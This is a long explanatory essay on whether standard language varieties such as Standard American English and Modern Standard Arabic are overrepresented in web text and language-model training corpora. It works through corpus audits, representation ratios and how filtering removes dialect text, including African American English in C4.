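# Whether standard dialects are overrepresented in digital text, and what this does to language models

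## Standard varieties, dialects and the text that language models learn from

A language model is a computer program that developers train to predict the next word in a very large body of writing, mostly collected from the web. ChatGPT and similar assistants are built on such models. Much of the writing is in standard varieties, the forms of a language that schools, governments and publishers favour, such as Standard American English (SAE) or Modern Standard Arabic. Many users speak something else at home. Researchers have therefore asked whether standard varieties take up more of the text than their number of speakers would suggest, whether developers widen the imbalance when they select text, and whether the finished model works less well for speakers of other varieties.

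### How a variety becomes the standard

A variety is any distinguishable form of a language. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) defines it more strictly as a population of texts, including conversations and speeches, distinguished by who produced them, in what setting and in what period. Language varies by setting even within one group of people, and linguists call these setting-based varieties registers. The same lawyer drafts contracts in one register and messages her sister in another. "Variety" and "dialect" are both neutral terms in linguistics, where Standard English counts as one dialect of English among many.

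Peter Trudgill, in *Standard English* (1999), describes standardisation as a combination of processes in which a society settles on a variety for particular purposes, dictionaries and grammar books give it a fixed public form, and usage that once varied becomes stable. On Trudgill's account, the English standard was the variety of the group with the most power, wealth and prestige, and schooling then strengthened its position. Nobody formally chose it. He estimates that roughly 12 to 15 per cent of people in Britain are native speakers of it, concentrated at the top of the social scale.

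Whether a sentence is standard depends on its grammar and has little to do with politeness or formality. Trudgill's example of very informal Standard English is "The old man was bloody knackered after his long trip", while "Father were very tired after his lengthy journey" is fairly formal but non-standard, because of the verb "were". So a web forum full of slang and swearing may still be written almost entirely in the standard variety.

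Linguists regard non-standard varieties as just as systematic as standard ones. The Linguistic Society of America, in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997), applied this view to African American English (AAE), the variety many Black Americans use, and rejected descriptions of it as slang or broken English. The evidence is that AAE has rules that allow some sentences and exclude others. According to the survey chapter *African American English*, from APiCS Online, "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, not that she is singing now, so a reader who takes this habitual "be" for a mistaken "is" gets the meaning wrong. The chapter also lists "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" as a good sentence, but a similar sentence about one particular pool is not, because a single built-in pool is there permanently rather than repeatedly.

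The other well-known feature is the omission of the copula, the linking verb "to be". Green's *African American English / Predicative noun phrases* lists both "She a teacher" and "She is a teacher" as AAE. Pullum's *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes* describes where speakers must keep the verb, including when it is stressed, in the past tense, after "I", and at the end of a phrase, as in "what color he is". Russian and Arabic have comparable rules. Because the omission is optional, an AAE speaker can write a whole paragraph with no visible mark of AAE, which makes AAE text hard to count.

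### Why much speech never becomes text

Standard English is the variety people normally use in writing, above all in print. Trudgill mentions that the *Sun*, a British newspaper with a largely working-class readership, is written by middle-class journalists in Standard English, like every other English newspaper. Most native speakers of English grow up with a non-standard variety but learn to write in the standard one. The number of people who speak a non-standard variety is therefore a poor guide to how much text exists in it.

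In some communities, the standard and everyday varieties are much further apart than in English. In *Diglossia*, Ferguson (1959) used the term for a stable situation in which people grow up speaking one variety and learn another, very different one through formal education, for writing and formal speech. He called the everyday variety L, for "low", and the formal one H, for "high". Arabic and Swiss German were two of his four main cases. A minority of British families speak Standard English at home, but in diglossia no part of the community uses H for ordinary conversation.

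Ferguson listed personal letters, newspaper editorials and university lectures as uses of H, and family conversation, radio soap operas and the captions of political cartoons as uses of L. The press even changed quoted speech into H. If somebody said *šāf*, the everyday Egyptian word for "see", the press printed the formal word, *raʾā*. The division is looser now because people write much as they talk in text messages and on social media, which came long after Ferguson wrote.

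Spelling is a further obstacle. L had no settled orthography in any of Ferguson's cases, so he had to pick a transcription for each before he could cite examples. A program that compares strings of letters treats one word with four spellings as four different words, each rarer than the word itself.

The shortage of dialect text does not reflect a limit on what people can say in a dialect. Trudgill describes two philosophy professors discussing Kant in Swiss German, with all the technical vocabulary, in a corridor of the University of Berne. Their conversation leaves no text for a model to learn from, and anything the professors publish on Kant will normally be in a written standard.

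### How developers turn text into a model

Companies with the strongest commercial models publish little about their training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage in the development of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that also released the data. It provides a concrete example of the usual sequence of stages.

Building a training corpus begins with a crawl, in which a program visits web pages and saves them. Most open training corpora draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of such pages. Olmo 3's developers also collected 238 million PDF documents, mainly from academic sites. These sources don't include private messages or conversations that nobody wrote down.

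Developers then filter the text by removing duplicates, keeping the languages they want and scoring documents for quality. The Olmo 3 team trained a program to classify documents by quality, using questions, instructions and chatbot conversations as good examples and a sample of web text as bad ones. They then divided the web pages into 24 topics with 20 quality bands each, and decided how often to use each band. One setting they illustrate drops the lowest 40 per cent of pages and uses the top 5 per cent seven times. A variety's share of the web can therefore differ a good deal from its share of the training text, depending on how its pages score.

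A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The average number of tokens per word, which researchers call fertility, is higher for some varieties than for others.

In pretraining, the longest stage, a model repeatedly predicts the next token. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", which is likely to be followed by "blue" or "clear" but not by "refrigerator". The model gives every possible next token a probability, and training raises the probability of the one that followed in the text. Constructions that are common in the corpus therefore get many more of these adjustments than rare ones. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens this way. It then went through a shorter stage of 100 billion tokens, chosen to improve its mathematics, coding and question answering. The developers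 label more than half of that material synthetic, meaning that machines generated or rewrote it.

The last stage, post-training, turns a text predictor into an assistant. The model first learns to imitate example answers, then learns from preferences, which are pairs of answers with one marked as better. Olmo 3 learned from these pairs directly. Other developers first train a reward model, which learns to score answers as the judges who marked the pairs did, and then use its scores to steer further training. Olmo 3 finished with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that post-training of the Olmo 3 family used 45 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the pretraining figure. This text still has a large influence on how the assistant writes, so the variety a model answers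 in need not match its pretraining corpus.

### Measuring surprise

Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts a text. Singh (2024), in *N-Grams and Language Models*, defines it as the Nth root of the inverse probability of the text, where N is the number of tokens. Suppose, with invented probabilities and one token per word, that a model reads the two AAE sentences above:

- "She is a teacher": 1/8 × 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4.
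- "She a teacher": 1/8 × 1/250 × 1/4 = 1/8,000, and the cube root of 8,000 is 20.

On average, the model's uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among 4 equally likely words in one case and 20 in the other. The whole difference comes from the "a" straight after "She"; the model assigns "teacher" the same probability in both cases. It may well interpret the sentence correctly. High perplexity shows that a model gave the wording a low probability, but a separate test is needed to tell whether it then gives a worse answer.

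### Five claims that can come apart

*Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) links these issues in a single argument: training data overrepresents SAE, models perform worse for speakers of other varieties, and model output strengthens the position of the standard. The argument is plausible, but it contains at least five claims, each of which could be true or false without the others.

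1. Standard varieties have a larger share of online text than of speakers.
2. Filtering widens the imbalance between the web and the training corpus.
3. Models absorb the imbalance, so that they predict and produce standard text more readily.
4. People who use other varieties get worse results.
5. Model output goes back onto the web and adds to the imbalance.

If standard varieties were overrepresented on the web and filters removed equal proportions of every variety, the training corpus would be exactly as skewed as the web. A model could assign low probability to dialect text and still correctly answer questions written in dialect. If its answers were worse, the cause might be the tokenizer or post-training, and the amount of dialect text in the training data might matter little.

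Grieve and colleagues predict that a model will process a group's language less accurately if that language is scarce in the training data. People often take this for granted, but it is a prediction from how training works, and there is a decent argument against it. Pullum notes that African American English (AAE) shares virtually all its words and most of its grammar with Standard English, so a model trained on trillions of tokens of Standard English has already learned most of AAE. The argument is weaker for Arabic, where even the words for common things like "nose" and "shoe" differ between the formal variety and the Egyptian one. If a model can learn a variety mostly from what it shares with the standard, the loss of accuracy should be small for AAE and larger for varieties further from their standard.

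Evidence of an imbalance between languages also tends to get used to support claims about dialects. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate that 60 per cent of online content is in English, although only 17 per cent of people speak it. This estimate does not show how the English content divides between SAE, AAE and other varieties.

### Overrepresented compared with what?

A group's representation ratio is its share of the text divided by its share of some baseline, with 1 meaning proportional. By the same estimate, the ratio for English is 60 divided by 17, or about 3.5. The difficulty is choosing the baseline. In *What "language" is a language model a model of?*, Trott responds to calls for more representative training data by asking what the data should be representative of. For standard varieties, there are at least four answers.

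The table below describes a hypothetical corpus of British writing that is 90 per cent Standard English. The share of speakers is the highest figure in Trudgill's range, and the other three shares are invented for the arithmetic.

| Baseline | Standard English share of the baseline | Representation ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Native speakers | 15% | 6.0 |
| People online, by native variety | 20% | 4.5 |
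| Everything said | 30% | 3.0 |
| Everything written | 95% | 0.95 |

The corpus is the same in every row, yet Standard English is heavily overrepresented by the first measure and slightly underrepresented by the last.

Measuring overrepresentation by counting speakers treats each person as having one variety, but many people have two. Some African Americans speak AAE natively, others use it as a second variety or only in close circles, and others don't speak it at all, so the Black share of the US population is only a proxy for the share who speak AAE. The measure is unusable for diglossic languages. Modern Standard Arabic, for example, has essentially no native speakers, so any amount of it in a corpus would count as overrepresentation.

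Counting only people who are online accounts for unequal internet access, but the result then varies by site. Smith and colleagues cite figures that put Reddit's users at 67 per cent male and 70 per cent White, but also note that Black Americans have historically been overrepresented on Twitter. A corpus that draws heavily on Reddit will therefore differ from one that draws heavily on Twitter.

Comparing digital text with everything people say is closest to how linguists think of a language, and it gives dialects their full weight, including in conversations like the Kant discussion in Berne. But there is no record of all speech, so any figure for a dialect's share of it is a guess. Comparing digital text with everything people write makes the standard look least overrepresented, because that writing already reflects the schooling and publishing habits that kept other varieties from being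 written.

The right baseline for judging whether standard dialects are overrepresented depends on the complaint. If the question is whether a technology serves everyone in proportion to their numbers, the baseline is how many people speak each variety. If the complaint is that developers distorted the material they collected, their corpus should be compared with what people had written. A corpus with almost no dialect could pass that test if people had written very little in dialect.

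## How much of each variety is in web text and training corpora

Web pages rarely carry a dialect label, so researchers infer the variety from the country in the web address, the spelling, or the output of a classifier. All of these methods produce errors, and some of the resulting figures reflect the method more than the actual mix of varieties on the web.

### Which country the text comes from

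In *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora*, Dunn and Adams (2020) compared where web text comes from with where people live. They took pages that Common Crawl saved between 2014 and 2017 and assigned each to a country by the ending of its address, so a .ca page counted as Canadian. After cleaning the text and removing duplicates, they had 16.65 billion words. They also collected 4.14 billion words of tweets from within 50 kilometres of 10,000 cities.

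South Asia had 2.7 per cent of the web words and 23.3 per cent of the world's people, so its representation ratio is 2.7 ÷ 23.3, or 0.12. The ratio for Western Europe is 14.6 ÷ 5.7, or 2.6. The average West European therefore accounts for about 22 times as much of this corpus as the average South Asian.

| Region | Share of people | Share of web words | Web ratio | Share of tweeted words | Twitter ratio |
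| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Asia | 23.3% | 2.7% | 0.12 | 8.0% | 0.34 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 10.1% | 2.6% | 0.26 | 6.1% | 0.60 |
| North America | 4.8% | 1.4% | 0.29 | 8.5% | 1.8 |
| Western Europe | 5.7% | 14.6% | 2.6 | 19.9% | 3.5 |
| Eastern Europe | 2.4% | 27.4% | 11.4 | 7.8% | 3.3 |

The web figure for North America is artificially low. Dunn and Adams dropped all .com pages because the address doesn't identify a country, and American sites mostly use .com and seldom .us. Estonia's figure is too high. Its share of the words exceeds its share of the world's people by 2.9 percentage points, and because Estonia has only about 1.3 million people, its share of the words is more than 150 times its share of people. This overstates how much Estonians write, because they use .ee a great deal. Dunn and Adams expected both distortions.

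Counting by server location has the reverse problem. A business in Delhi can rent an American server, so this method can count writing from other countries as American. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) cites an estimate that 51.3 per cent of the content in C4, a widely used English corpus that Google made from Common Crawl, is on servers in the United States and 3.4 per cent is on servers in India. The American share of web text is therefore either around 1 per cent or around half, depending on the method and the corpus.

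The evidence for the South Asian shortage is stronger. Both methods miss some Indian pages because Indian sites also use .com addresses and foreign servers. But the tweets include their own locations, and South Asia's ratio in the tweets is still only 0.34. Not every phone provides its location, though, and Dunn and Adams suspected that fewer tweets from poorer countries include one.

Across countries, the amount of web text hardly correlates with the amount of Twitter text (r = 0.05). Dunn and Adams concluded that the two sources represent different populations and thought their collection methods were unlikely to be the cause. But the missing .com pages must explain some of the mismatch, because North America's share is large in the tweets and small in the web text. The two sources should also differ because Common Crawl does not save pages that require a login, so it omits a lot of social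 media (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026).

*FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) uses web addresses to assign pages to regions in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large open corpora drawn from Common Crawl. Every region has some text on every cultural topic in the audit, but the amounts differ between regions by a factor of more than 100.

*Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) lists 48.8 billion tokens of digital text for Spain, 12.8 billion for Argentina, 10.8 billion for Mexico and 4.9 billion for Colombia. That is about 1,000 tokens per person in Spain (population roughly 48 million), 94 in Colombia (52 million) and 83 in Mexico (130 million). A model trained on text in these proportions would learn mostly the Spanish of Spain, where about one in ten Spanish speakers lives.

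*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024) reports that creators at African and South American organisations account for less than 0.2 per cent of the tokens in the text datasets it audited. This figure measures who compiles the data rather than how much of each language variety the data contains, since a laboratory in California can compile Nigerian text.

Counts by country show whose writing is scarce, but they do not identify dialects. A page from India may be in Hindi, Tamil or English that would be standard in Britain. Mexico and Spain each have an educated written standard, so the Spanish figures may be of little use for measuring non-standard speech in either country. Researchers have to look at the words to get closer to identifying dialects.

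### American English against British English

In *Which English Do LLMs Prefer?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compared two standard varieties, American and British English, in training corpora, tokenizers and the answers that models write. They compiled 1,813 pairs of equivalent words that differ in spelling ("color" and "colour") or vocabulary ("vacation" and "holiday"). For each pair, they calculated the American form's share of the two forms' total occurrences in a corpus, then combined the results across pairs.

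Word lists miss differences such as the one between "I just ate" and "I've just eaten", so Nayeem and Rafiei also devised a score called DiAlign, which compares the phrases in a text with those in American and British books in the Google Books collection.

1. Break the text into phrases of two to five words. Drop any phrase that contains the name of a person, place or organisation, or that has only function words such as "of the".
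2. Look up the phrase's frequency in American books (A) and British books (B). Drop it if either is zero.
3. Calculate log₂(A/B), which is positive for American phrases and negative for British ones.
4. Multiply the size of that number by |A − B| / (A + B), a weight close to zero when both countries use the phrase about equally. A phrase with a word from the 1,813 pairs gets an additional boost.
5. Add up the American points and the British points. The American score is the American points divided by the total, and the text goes to whichever side has more.

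Suppose only two phrases remain after the first two steps (the frequencies here are invented). "City centre" is eight times as common in British books, so it adds 3 × 7/9, or 2.33, British points. "Long vacation" is four times as common in American books, so it adds 2 × 3/5, or 1.2, American points. The text is therefore 66 per cent British (2.33 ÷ 3.53). The boost does not change this percentage because it applies to both phrases.

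Nayeem and Rafiei limited DiAlign to American and British English because Google Books separates only those two, so the method must label an Indian, Australian or African American text as one or the other. Its second step also discards any phrase that never occurs in one country's books, although such a phrase would be the clearest evidence of a text's variety.

American forms led in all six corpora that they audited.

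| Corpus | Main content | American spelling | American vocabulary | Texts that DiAlign classes as American |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BookCorpus | Books | 87% | 75% | 80% |
| Wikipedia | Encyclopedia | 73% | 61% | 72% |
| C4 | Web pages | 75% | 67% | 74% |
| RefinedWeb | Web pages | 77% | 68% | 74% |
| RedPajama (sample) | Mixed | 76% | 66% | 72% |
| Dolma (sample) | Mixed | 77% | 68% | 75% |

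The word counts contain errors in both directions. Nayeem and Rafiei treat "-ize" spellings as American, but Oxford University Press uses them too, so some British writing counts as American. Americans also write "holiday" when they mean Thanksgiving, and each of those uses counts as British. This may partly explain why vocabulary looks more balanced than spelling. Still, American English is in the majority in every corpus by three different measures, so the majority itself is not in much doubt.

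The table gives the extra tokens that British words need compared with their American equivalents, then the share of the models' answers that DiAlign classed as American. Nayeem and Rafiei took the questions from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and removed any that contained a word from their pairs of British and American words.

| Model | Extra tokens, British spelling | Extra tokens, British vocabulary | American answers by default | American answers when asked for British English |
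| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 4.5% | 16.3% | 79% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.8% | 15.9% | 75% | 47% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.4% | 16.3% | 69% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3% | 12.7% | 75% | 42% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2.9% | 13.9% | 74% | 48% |
| Falcon3-7B | 4.9% | 18.7% | 74% | 66% |
| Velvet-2B | −0.7% | 13.3% | 73% | 69% |

Nayeem and Rafiei interpret the tokenizer gap as latent favouritism towards American forms. Some of the gap is probably due to word length. "Colour", "jewellery" and "programme" have more letters than their American equivalents, and longer words tend to need more tokens even when the tokenizer's training text is balanced. The practical effect is also small. If one word in fifty has a distinct British spelling and those words need 5 per cent more tokens, the whole text needs only about 0.1 per cent more.

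The tokenizer gap does not predict what the models write, either. Gemma has the largest spelling gap in the table but the lowest share of American answers by default. Velvet, an Italian model, has no significant spelling gap, yet it gave American answers most often when asked for British English. The two models that barely responded to that request, Velvet and Falcon3, are the smallest in the table. StableLM, a British model of similar size with a tokenizer much like GPT-4's, reduced its share of American answers only from 74 to 70 per cent. Small models tend to follow instructions less well, which seems to explain these weak responses better than tokenization does.

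DiAlign classified 72 to 80 per cent of the corpus texts and 69 to 79 per cent of the models' default answers as American, so there is no sign here that the answers are more American than the training text. The comparison is loose, because several of the developers do not disclose their training data. On informal questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations, the American share of default answers was slightly lower, at 66 to 77 per cent. When the larger models were asked for British English on these questions, that share fell to between 30 and 42 per cent. Some of those American answers may only lack a clear British marker, since DiAlign classifies every text as either American or British.

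Nayeem and Rafiei found that all six corpora differed significantly from an even split between the two varieties, but there is no obvious reason to expect an even split. The United States has about five times as many people as Britain, so a split proportional to population would be 5/6, or 83 per cent, American. In a corpus that is 75 per cent American, American English has 0.9 times its proportional share and British English has 1.5 times, so British English would be overrepresented.

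The result reverses if the baseline includes other countries that follow British norms. This is closer to the argument of Nayeem and Rafiei, who point to South Asia, Nigeria and Singapore, where British English retains its standing in schools, law and government. India has about twenty times Britain's population. If a tenth of Indians write English on the British model, they add twice Britain's population to the baseline, which lowers the American share to 5/8 and raises the American ratio to 1.2. If the people who follow British norms outnumber Americans two to one, the ratio is 2.25. The ratio is 1 when they number 5/3 of Britain's population, and Britain, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand together come close to that without any Indians or Nigerians.

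American English is probably overrepresented relative to its share of people who write in one of the two standards, but by a factor closer to two than to ten. This imbalance is modest compared with the one between standard and non-standard English.

### African American English

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, looked for AAE in 12 open training corpora. They used an existing classifier fitted to Twitter posts, and counted a document as AAE if that was the classifier's most likely label. AAE made up 0.07 per cent of documents in C4, 0.12 per cent in Dolma and 0.007 per cent in RedPajama. The lowest share was 0.0009 per cent, in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, and the highest was 0.18 per cent, in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2. The highest figure is uncertain because it comes from a sample with a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points, and the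 raw document counts for that sample give a share closer to 0.4 per cent.

Black Americans are about 13 per cent of the US population. Dividing AAE's 0.07 per cent share of C4 by that baseline gives a ratio of about 0.005, or roughly a two-hundredth of a proportional share. This baseline is too high, since many Black Americans do not speak AAE and much of C4 is not American. If half of Black Americans speak it and half of C4 comes from the United States, the baseline drops to 3.25 per cent and the ratio rises to about 0.02. No plausible adjustment to the number of speakers brings the ratio near 1. It could be much higher if the baseline were AAE's share of what people write, but nobody has measured that share.

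Deas and colleagues then checked the classifier by having three annotators judge 1,054 of the texts it had picked out of C4. The annotators had training in linguistics and described themselves as native speakers of AAE. Most of the texts had no identifiable AAE features, and many were lists of search terms and the names of artists such as Lil Wayne.

The classifier was less accurate when it assigned higher probabilities. Annotators found AAE features in 44.7 per cent of texts with a classifier probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23 per cent of those above 0.9. A page that repeats rappers' names fifty times gives a word-based classifier a very strong signal but contains no AAE grammar. Raising the threshold, the usual way to make a classifier more reliable, would have made this count less accurate.

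The annotators judged that 51 per cent of the C4 texts that seemed to have AAE features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. They thought a machine had produced most of those. Others came from company social media accounts ("Ball out by clicking the link below") or from forum users exaggerating the dialect. The 51 per cent is probably somewhat too high, because judges in an earlier study by some of the same researchers considered 21 per cent of human-written AAE texts unnatural or not human.

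Song lyrics were also common. About 12 per cent of the AAE documents in C4 shared a run of eight tokens with known hip hop lyrics, as did nearly 15 per cent in a version of C4 made without the banned-word filter. These are minimum estimates, because no collection of lyrics is complete and web pages often censor or respell the words. Lyrics can be authentic AAE, but they are not written the way people write everyday questions to a chatbot.

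The unfiltered C4 also represents AAE grammar unevenly. A second classifier found that omitted "to be" and multiple negation were among the most frequent AAE features. It seldom found plurals without "-s" or sentences that begin with a negative verb, such as "Don't nobody know", though both are common in AAE speech. A model trained on this text therefore gets far more examples of some AAE features than of others.

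The evidence is weaker for the paper's warning that over a quarter of the AAE texts in C4 may be inappropriate for a model to generate. The annotators barely agreed on which texts were inappropriate (κ = 0.188, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and their agreement on which texts reinforced stereotypes was no better than chance.

The annotators' findings can be used to correct the C4 figure for false positives. About 42 per cent of the texts with a probability above 0.5 had AAE features, after weighting by the number of documents at each level of confidence. If that rate applied to every document in the count, AAE's share of C4 would fall from 0.07 to about 0.03 per cent. Counting only texts that seemed to be by native speakers would halve it again. But only about 60,000 of the 280,604 documents scored above 0.5, and the rate may be higher or lower among the rest.

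False negatives lower the estimate by an unknown amount. The annotators looked only at texts the classifier had selected, so their work doesn't show how much AAE is in the rest. The classifier was trained on tweets and assigns one label to a whole document, so it can easily miss a long news story that quotes an AAE speaker, or a recipe blog with AAE in the comments. C4 has 365 million documents, so if just one in a thousand of the unselected documents contained some AAE, the classifier would have missed more AAE documents than it found.

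The true share could therefore be several times higher or lower than 0.07 per cent. AAE would still be scarce relative to its number of speakers, because reaching even the generous baseline of 3.25 per cent would take nearly 12 million AAE documents, or about one page in thirty.

### Standard and spoken Arabic

Arabic allows a more direct comparison between casual writing and a web corpus. Nagoudi, Abdul-Mageed and colleagues (2022), in *JASMINE*, ran the same classifier on 100 million samples of Arabic web text and 100 million Arabic tweets. The web text came from mC4, a multilingual counterpart of C4, after some further cleaning. The classifier labelled 5.7 per cent of the web sentences and 28.4 per cent of the tweets as dialect.

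The tweets can serve as a baseline for casual writing. Dialect's share of the web text is 0.2 times its share of the tweets (5.7 ÷ 28.4), while the standard's share is 1.3 times as large (94.3 ÷ 71.6). A tweet and a web sentence are different units, which weakens the comparison, but classifier error is a bigger problem. This classifier scored about 88 out of 100 on a combined measure of false positives and misses, so it could well mislabel one standard sentence in twenty as dialect. Those errors alone would account for most of the 5.7 per cent, while the tweet figure would stay above 20 per cent after correcting for them. The real gap between web text and tweets may therefore be much wider than fivefold.

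Other counts of Arabic web text differ enormously.

| Source of the count | Unit | Text not labelled standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *ARBERT & MARBERT* (2021), on the OSCAR corpus | Tokens | 0.1% (Egyptian only) |
| *FineWeb2* (2025) | Documents | 4.9% (Moroccan and Egyptian only) |
| Nagoudi and colleagues, on web text | Sentences | 5.7% |
| Boukhalfa, Bouache and Dahmane (2026), in *AQL-Lite* | Tokens | 15.4% |
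| Suwaileh, Kutlu and colleagues (2016), in *ArabicWeb16* | Pages | 21% |

OSCAR and FineWeb2 both come from Common Crawl, so the labelling tool probably explains much of the difference between their figures of 0.1 and 4.9 per cent. OSCAR's developers used a general language identifier, which labelled 3.8 million tokens as Egyptian Arabic and 3.4 billion as standard Arabic. The AQL-Lite figure covers everything that a purpose-built classifier did not label as Modern Standard Arabic, about 50 billion of 325 billion tokens, all of which the developers then discarded.

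The classifier's training set is a likelier cause of the 21 per cent from ArabicWeb16 than the way Suwaileh and colleagues gathered the pages. The set had equal numbers of examples for the standard and for each of four dialect groups, so four-fifths of the examples were dialect, which would bias the classifier towards dialect when a page was ambiguous. Suwaileh and colleagues did look for dialect, partly by searching for dialect words to find starting points. But their classifier also labelled 24 per cent of the Arabic part of a general 2009 crawl as something other than standard, and that crawl was not designed to find dialect.

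Figures for individual dialects are even less reliable. Egyptian is the most widely spoken variety of Arabic, according to *TyDi QA-WANA* (2025). A second classifier that Nagoudi and colleagues used labelled 80 per cent of the dialectal Arabic in their web text as Egyptian, but it scored only about 40 out of 100. *FineWeb2*, by contrast, has nearly three Moroccan documents for every Egyptian one. Either the two corpora contain very different Arabic, or at least one of the tools often fails to distinguish Moroccan pages from Egyptian ones.

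## What filtering removes between the web and the training set

Developers had already filtered most of the corpora in these counts. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that filtering reduced C4 from 1.1 billion English pages in one Common Crawl snapshot to 365 million.

### How a filter can remove dialect by accident

Language identification usually comes first. The most widely used type of identifier, fastText, uses the words and short letter sequences on a page to compute a probability for each language it covers. Developers keep the page if the probability of the language they want is above a cutoff. C4's developers used a different tool with a cutoff of 0.99. Spellings such as "dat" and "finna" are rare in the English examples that identifiers learn from, so a page full of them might score 0.95 for English and be removed at that cutoff, even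 though no other language is a likely match.

Simple rules on length and layout come next. C4 excludes every line that does not end in a punctuation mark and every page with fewer than five sentences. These rules remove menus and buttons, but also a lot of chat and comments, where people are most likely to write as they talk.

A blocklist removes any page that contains a listed word, however long the page is. C4's developers borrowed a list made to keep obscene words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list includes "sex" and a form of the n-word that many Black speakers use among themselves.

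A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labelled as offensive or harmless. If the labellers think a dialect sounds rude, the classifier learns to treat the dialect's ordinary words as signs of toxicity.

Quality classifiers learn to tell text that developers admire from ordinary web text. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the one that OpenAI used for GPT-3, an early large model:

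1. Collect good examples from Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to.
2. Collect an equal amount of random text from Common Crawl as the bad examples.
3. Give each word or short phrase a weight, positive if it points to the good examples and negative if it points to the bad ones.
4. Add up the weights on a new page and convert the total into a probability that the page is high quality.

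A dialect phrase that appears in web comments but rarely in Wikipedia or published books gets a negative weight in the classifier, even if nobody judged it to be bad writing. Some newer classifiers are trained on a large language model's ratings. For FineWeb-Edu, a model scored a sample of pages for educational value, and a smaller classifier trained on those scores then rated the whole crawl.

Another method, perplexity filtering, keeps the pages that a small model trained on Wikipedia predicts well. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this will mainly preserve Standard American English written in the third person.

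### The C4 blocklist

C4 exists in versions with and without the blocklist, so its effect is easy to isolate. Deas and colleagues counted the documents in each version that their classifier labelled as African American English (AAE).

| | Before the blocklist | After the blocklist | Lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents classified as AAE | 447,032 | 280,604 | 37% |
| All documents | 395 million | 365 million | 8% |

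The blocklist kept 63 per cent of the AAE documents and 92 per cent of all documents, so AAE's share of the corpus fell by about a third (0.63 ÷ 0.92 = 0.68). Dodge and colleagues had found much the same pattern in the original audit four years earlier. The blocklist removed 42 per cent of AAE documents and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English.

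The two studies used the same classifier, so their agreement does not rule out labeling errors. The classifier learned from the words in tweets, and it probably associates the n-word form on the blocklist with AAE. If so, some pages count as AAE partly because they contain a blocked word, which inflates the measured loss of AAE text. AAE recipes and church newsletters are much less likely to contain a blocked word.

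Song lyrics account for little of the loss. Documents with detectable hip hop lyrics made up nearly 15 per cent of AAE documents before the blocklist and about 12 per cent after, which works out to a fall from roughly 67,000 documents to 34,000, or half. The remaining AAE documents fell from about 380,000 to 247,000, a loss of 35 per cent, which is more than four times the overall rate.

The blocklist also changed how common different features of AAE were in the training data. Omission of "to be" was the most common feature before filtering but was far less prominent afterwards. Deas and colleagues suggest that filtering may therefore affect AAE speakers from different regions and classes unequally.

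### Whose writing scores well

Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of the GPT-3 classifier on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers, which are useful because the genre stays the same while the writers' circumstances vary. The classifier gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas.

Each effect was modest. A school's average score rose by 1 percentage point when home values doubled, or when the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher. Together, the estimates imply that a school in an entirely urban county where 60 per cent of adults have degrees would score about 11 points higher than one in an entirely rural county where 20 per cent do and homes cost a quarter as much. Subject matter had a larger effect. An opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the election scored 35 points higher than one about food.

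Gururangan and colleagues found that a quality classifier scored school newspapers differently depending on the writers' social background, even though most of these newspapers presumably aim for standard English. The scores had little to do with accuracy, since articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets got indistinguishable scores. The study makes a penalty for dialect plausible but does not establish one, because it did not measure dialect.

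In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with a page describing the owner, extracted details such as occupation and country, and scored another page from each site with ten filters. Topic had the strongest influence on most quality classifiers. Classifiers trained on pages linked on Reddit or Wikipedia, for example, scored news sites high and sites about homes and furniture low.

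Geography mattered more for language identification. When Lucy and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring pages, one identifier, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from East Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the pages mixed languages, while others were in English but contained local names that the identifiers mistook for another language. Asian pages still scored lowest on all four identifiers after adjustment for topic and length. The true gap may be larger, because the study began with pages that fastText had already scored above 0.5 for English.

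Lucy and colleagues expected organisations, which have editors to polish their text, to do better than individuals, but individuals did better on every filter. One set of simple rules removed 25.9 per cent of individuals' pages and 28.3 per cent of organisations' pages, which tend to be shorter and more repetitive. The filters therefore select for more than polish, and a personal voice is not much of a disadvantage if the page has enough connected prose.

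### Sixteen filters on AAE

Deas and colleagues ran the most direct test of how filters treat AAE. They took equal numbers of AAE and standard documents from RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered crawl, and scored them with 16 language, toxicity and quality filters. Thirteen of the filters gave the standard documents higher average scores.

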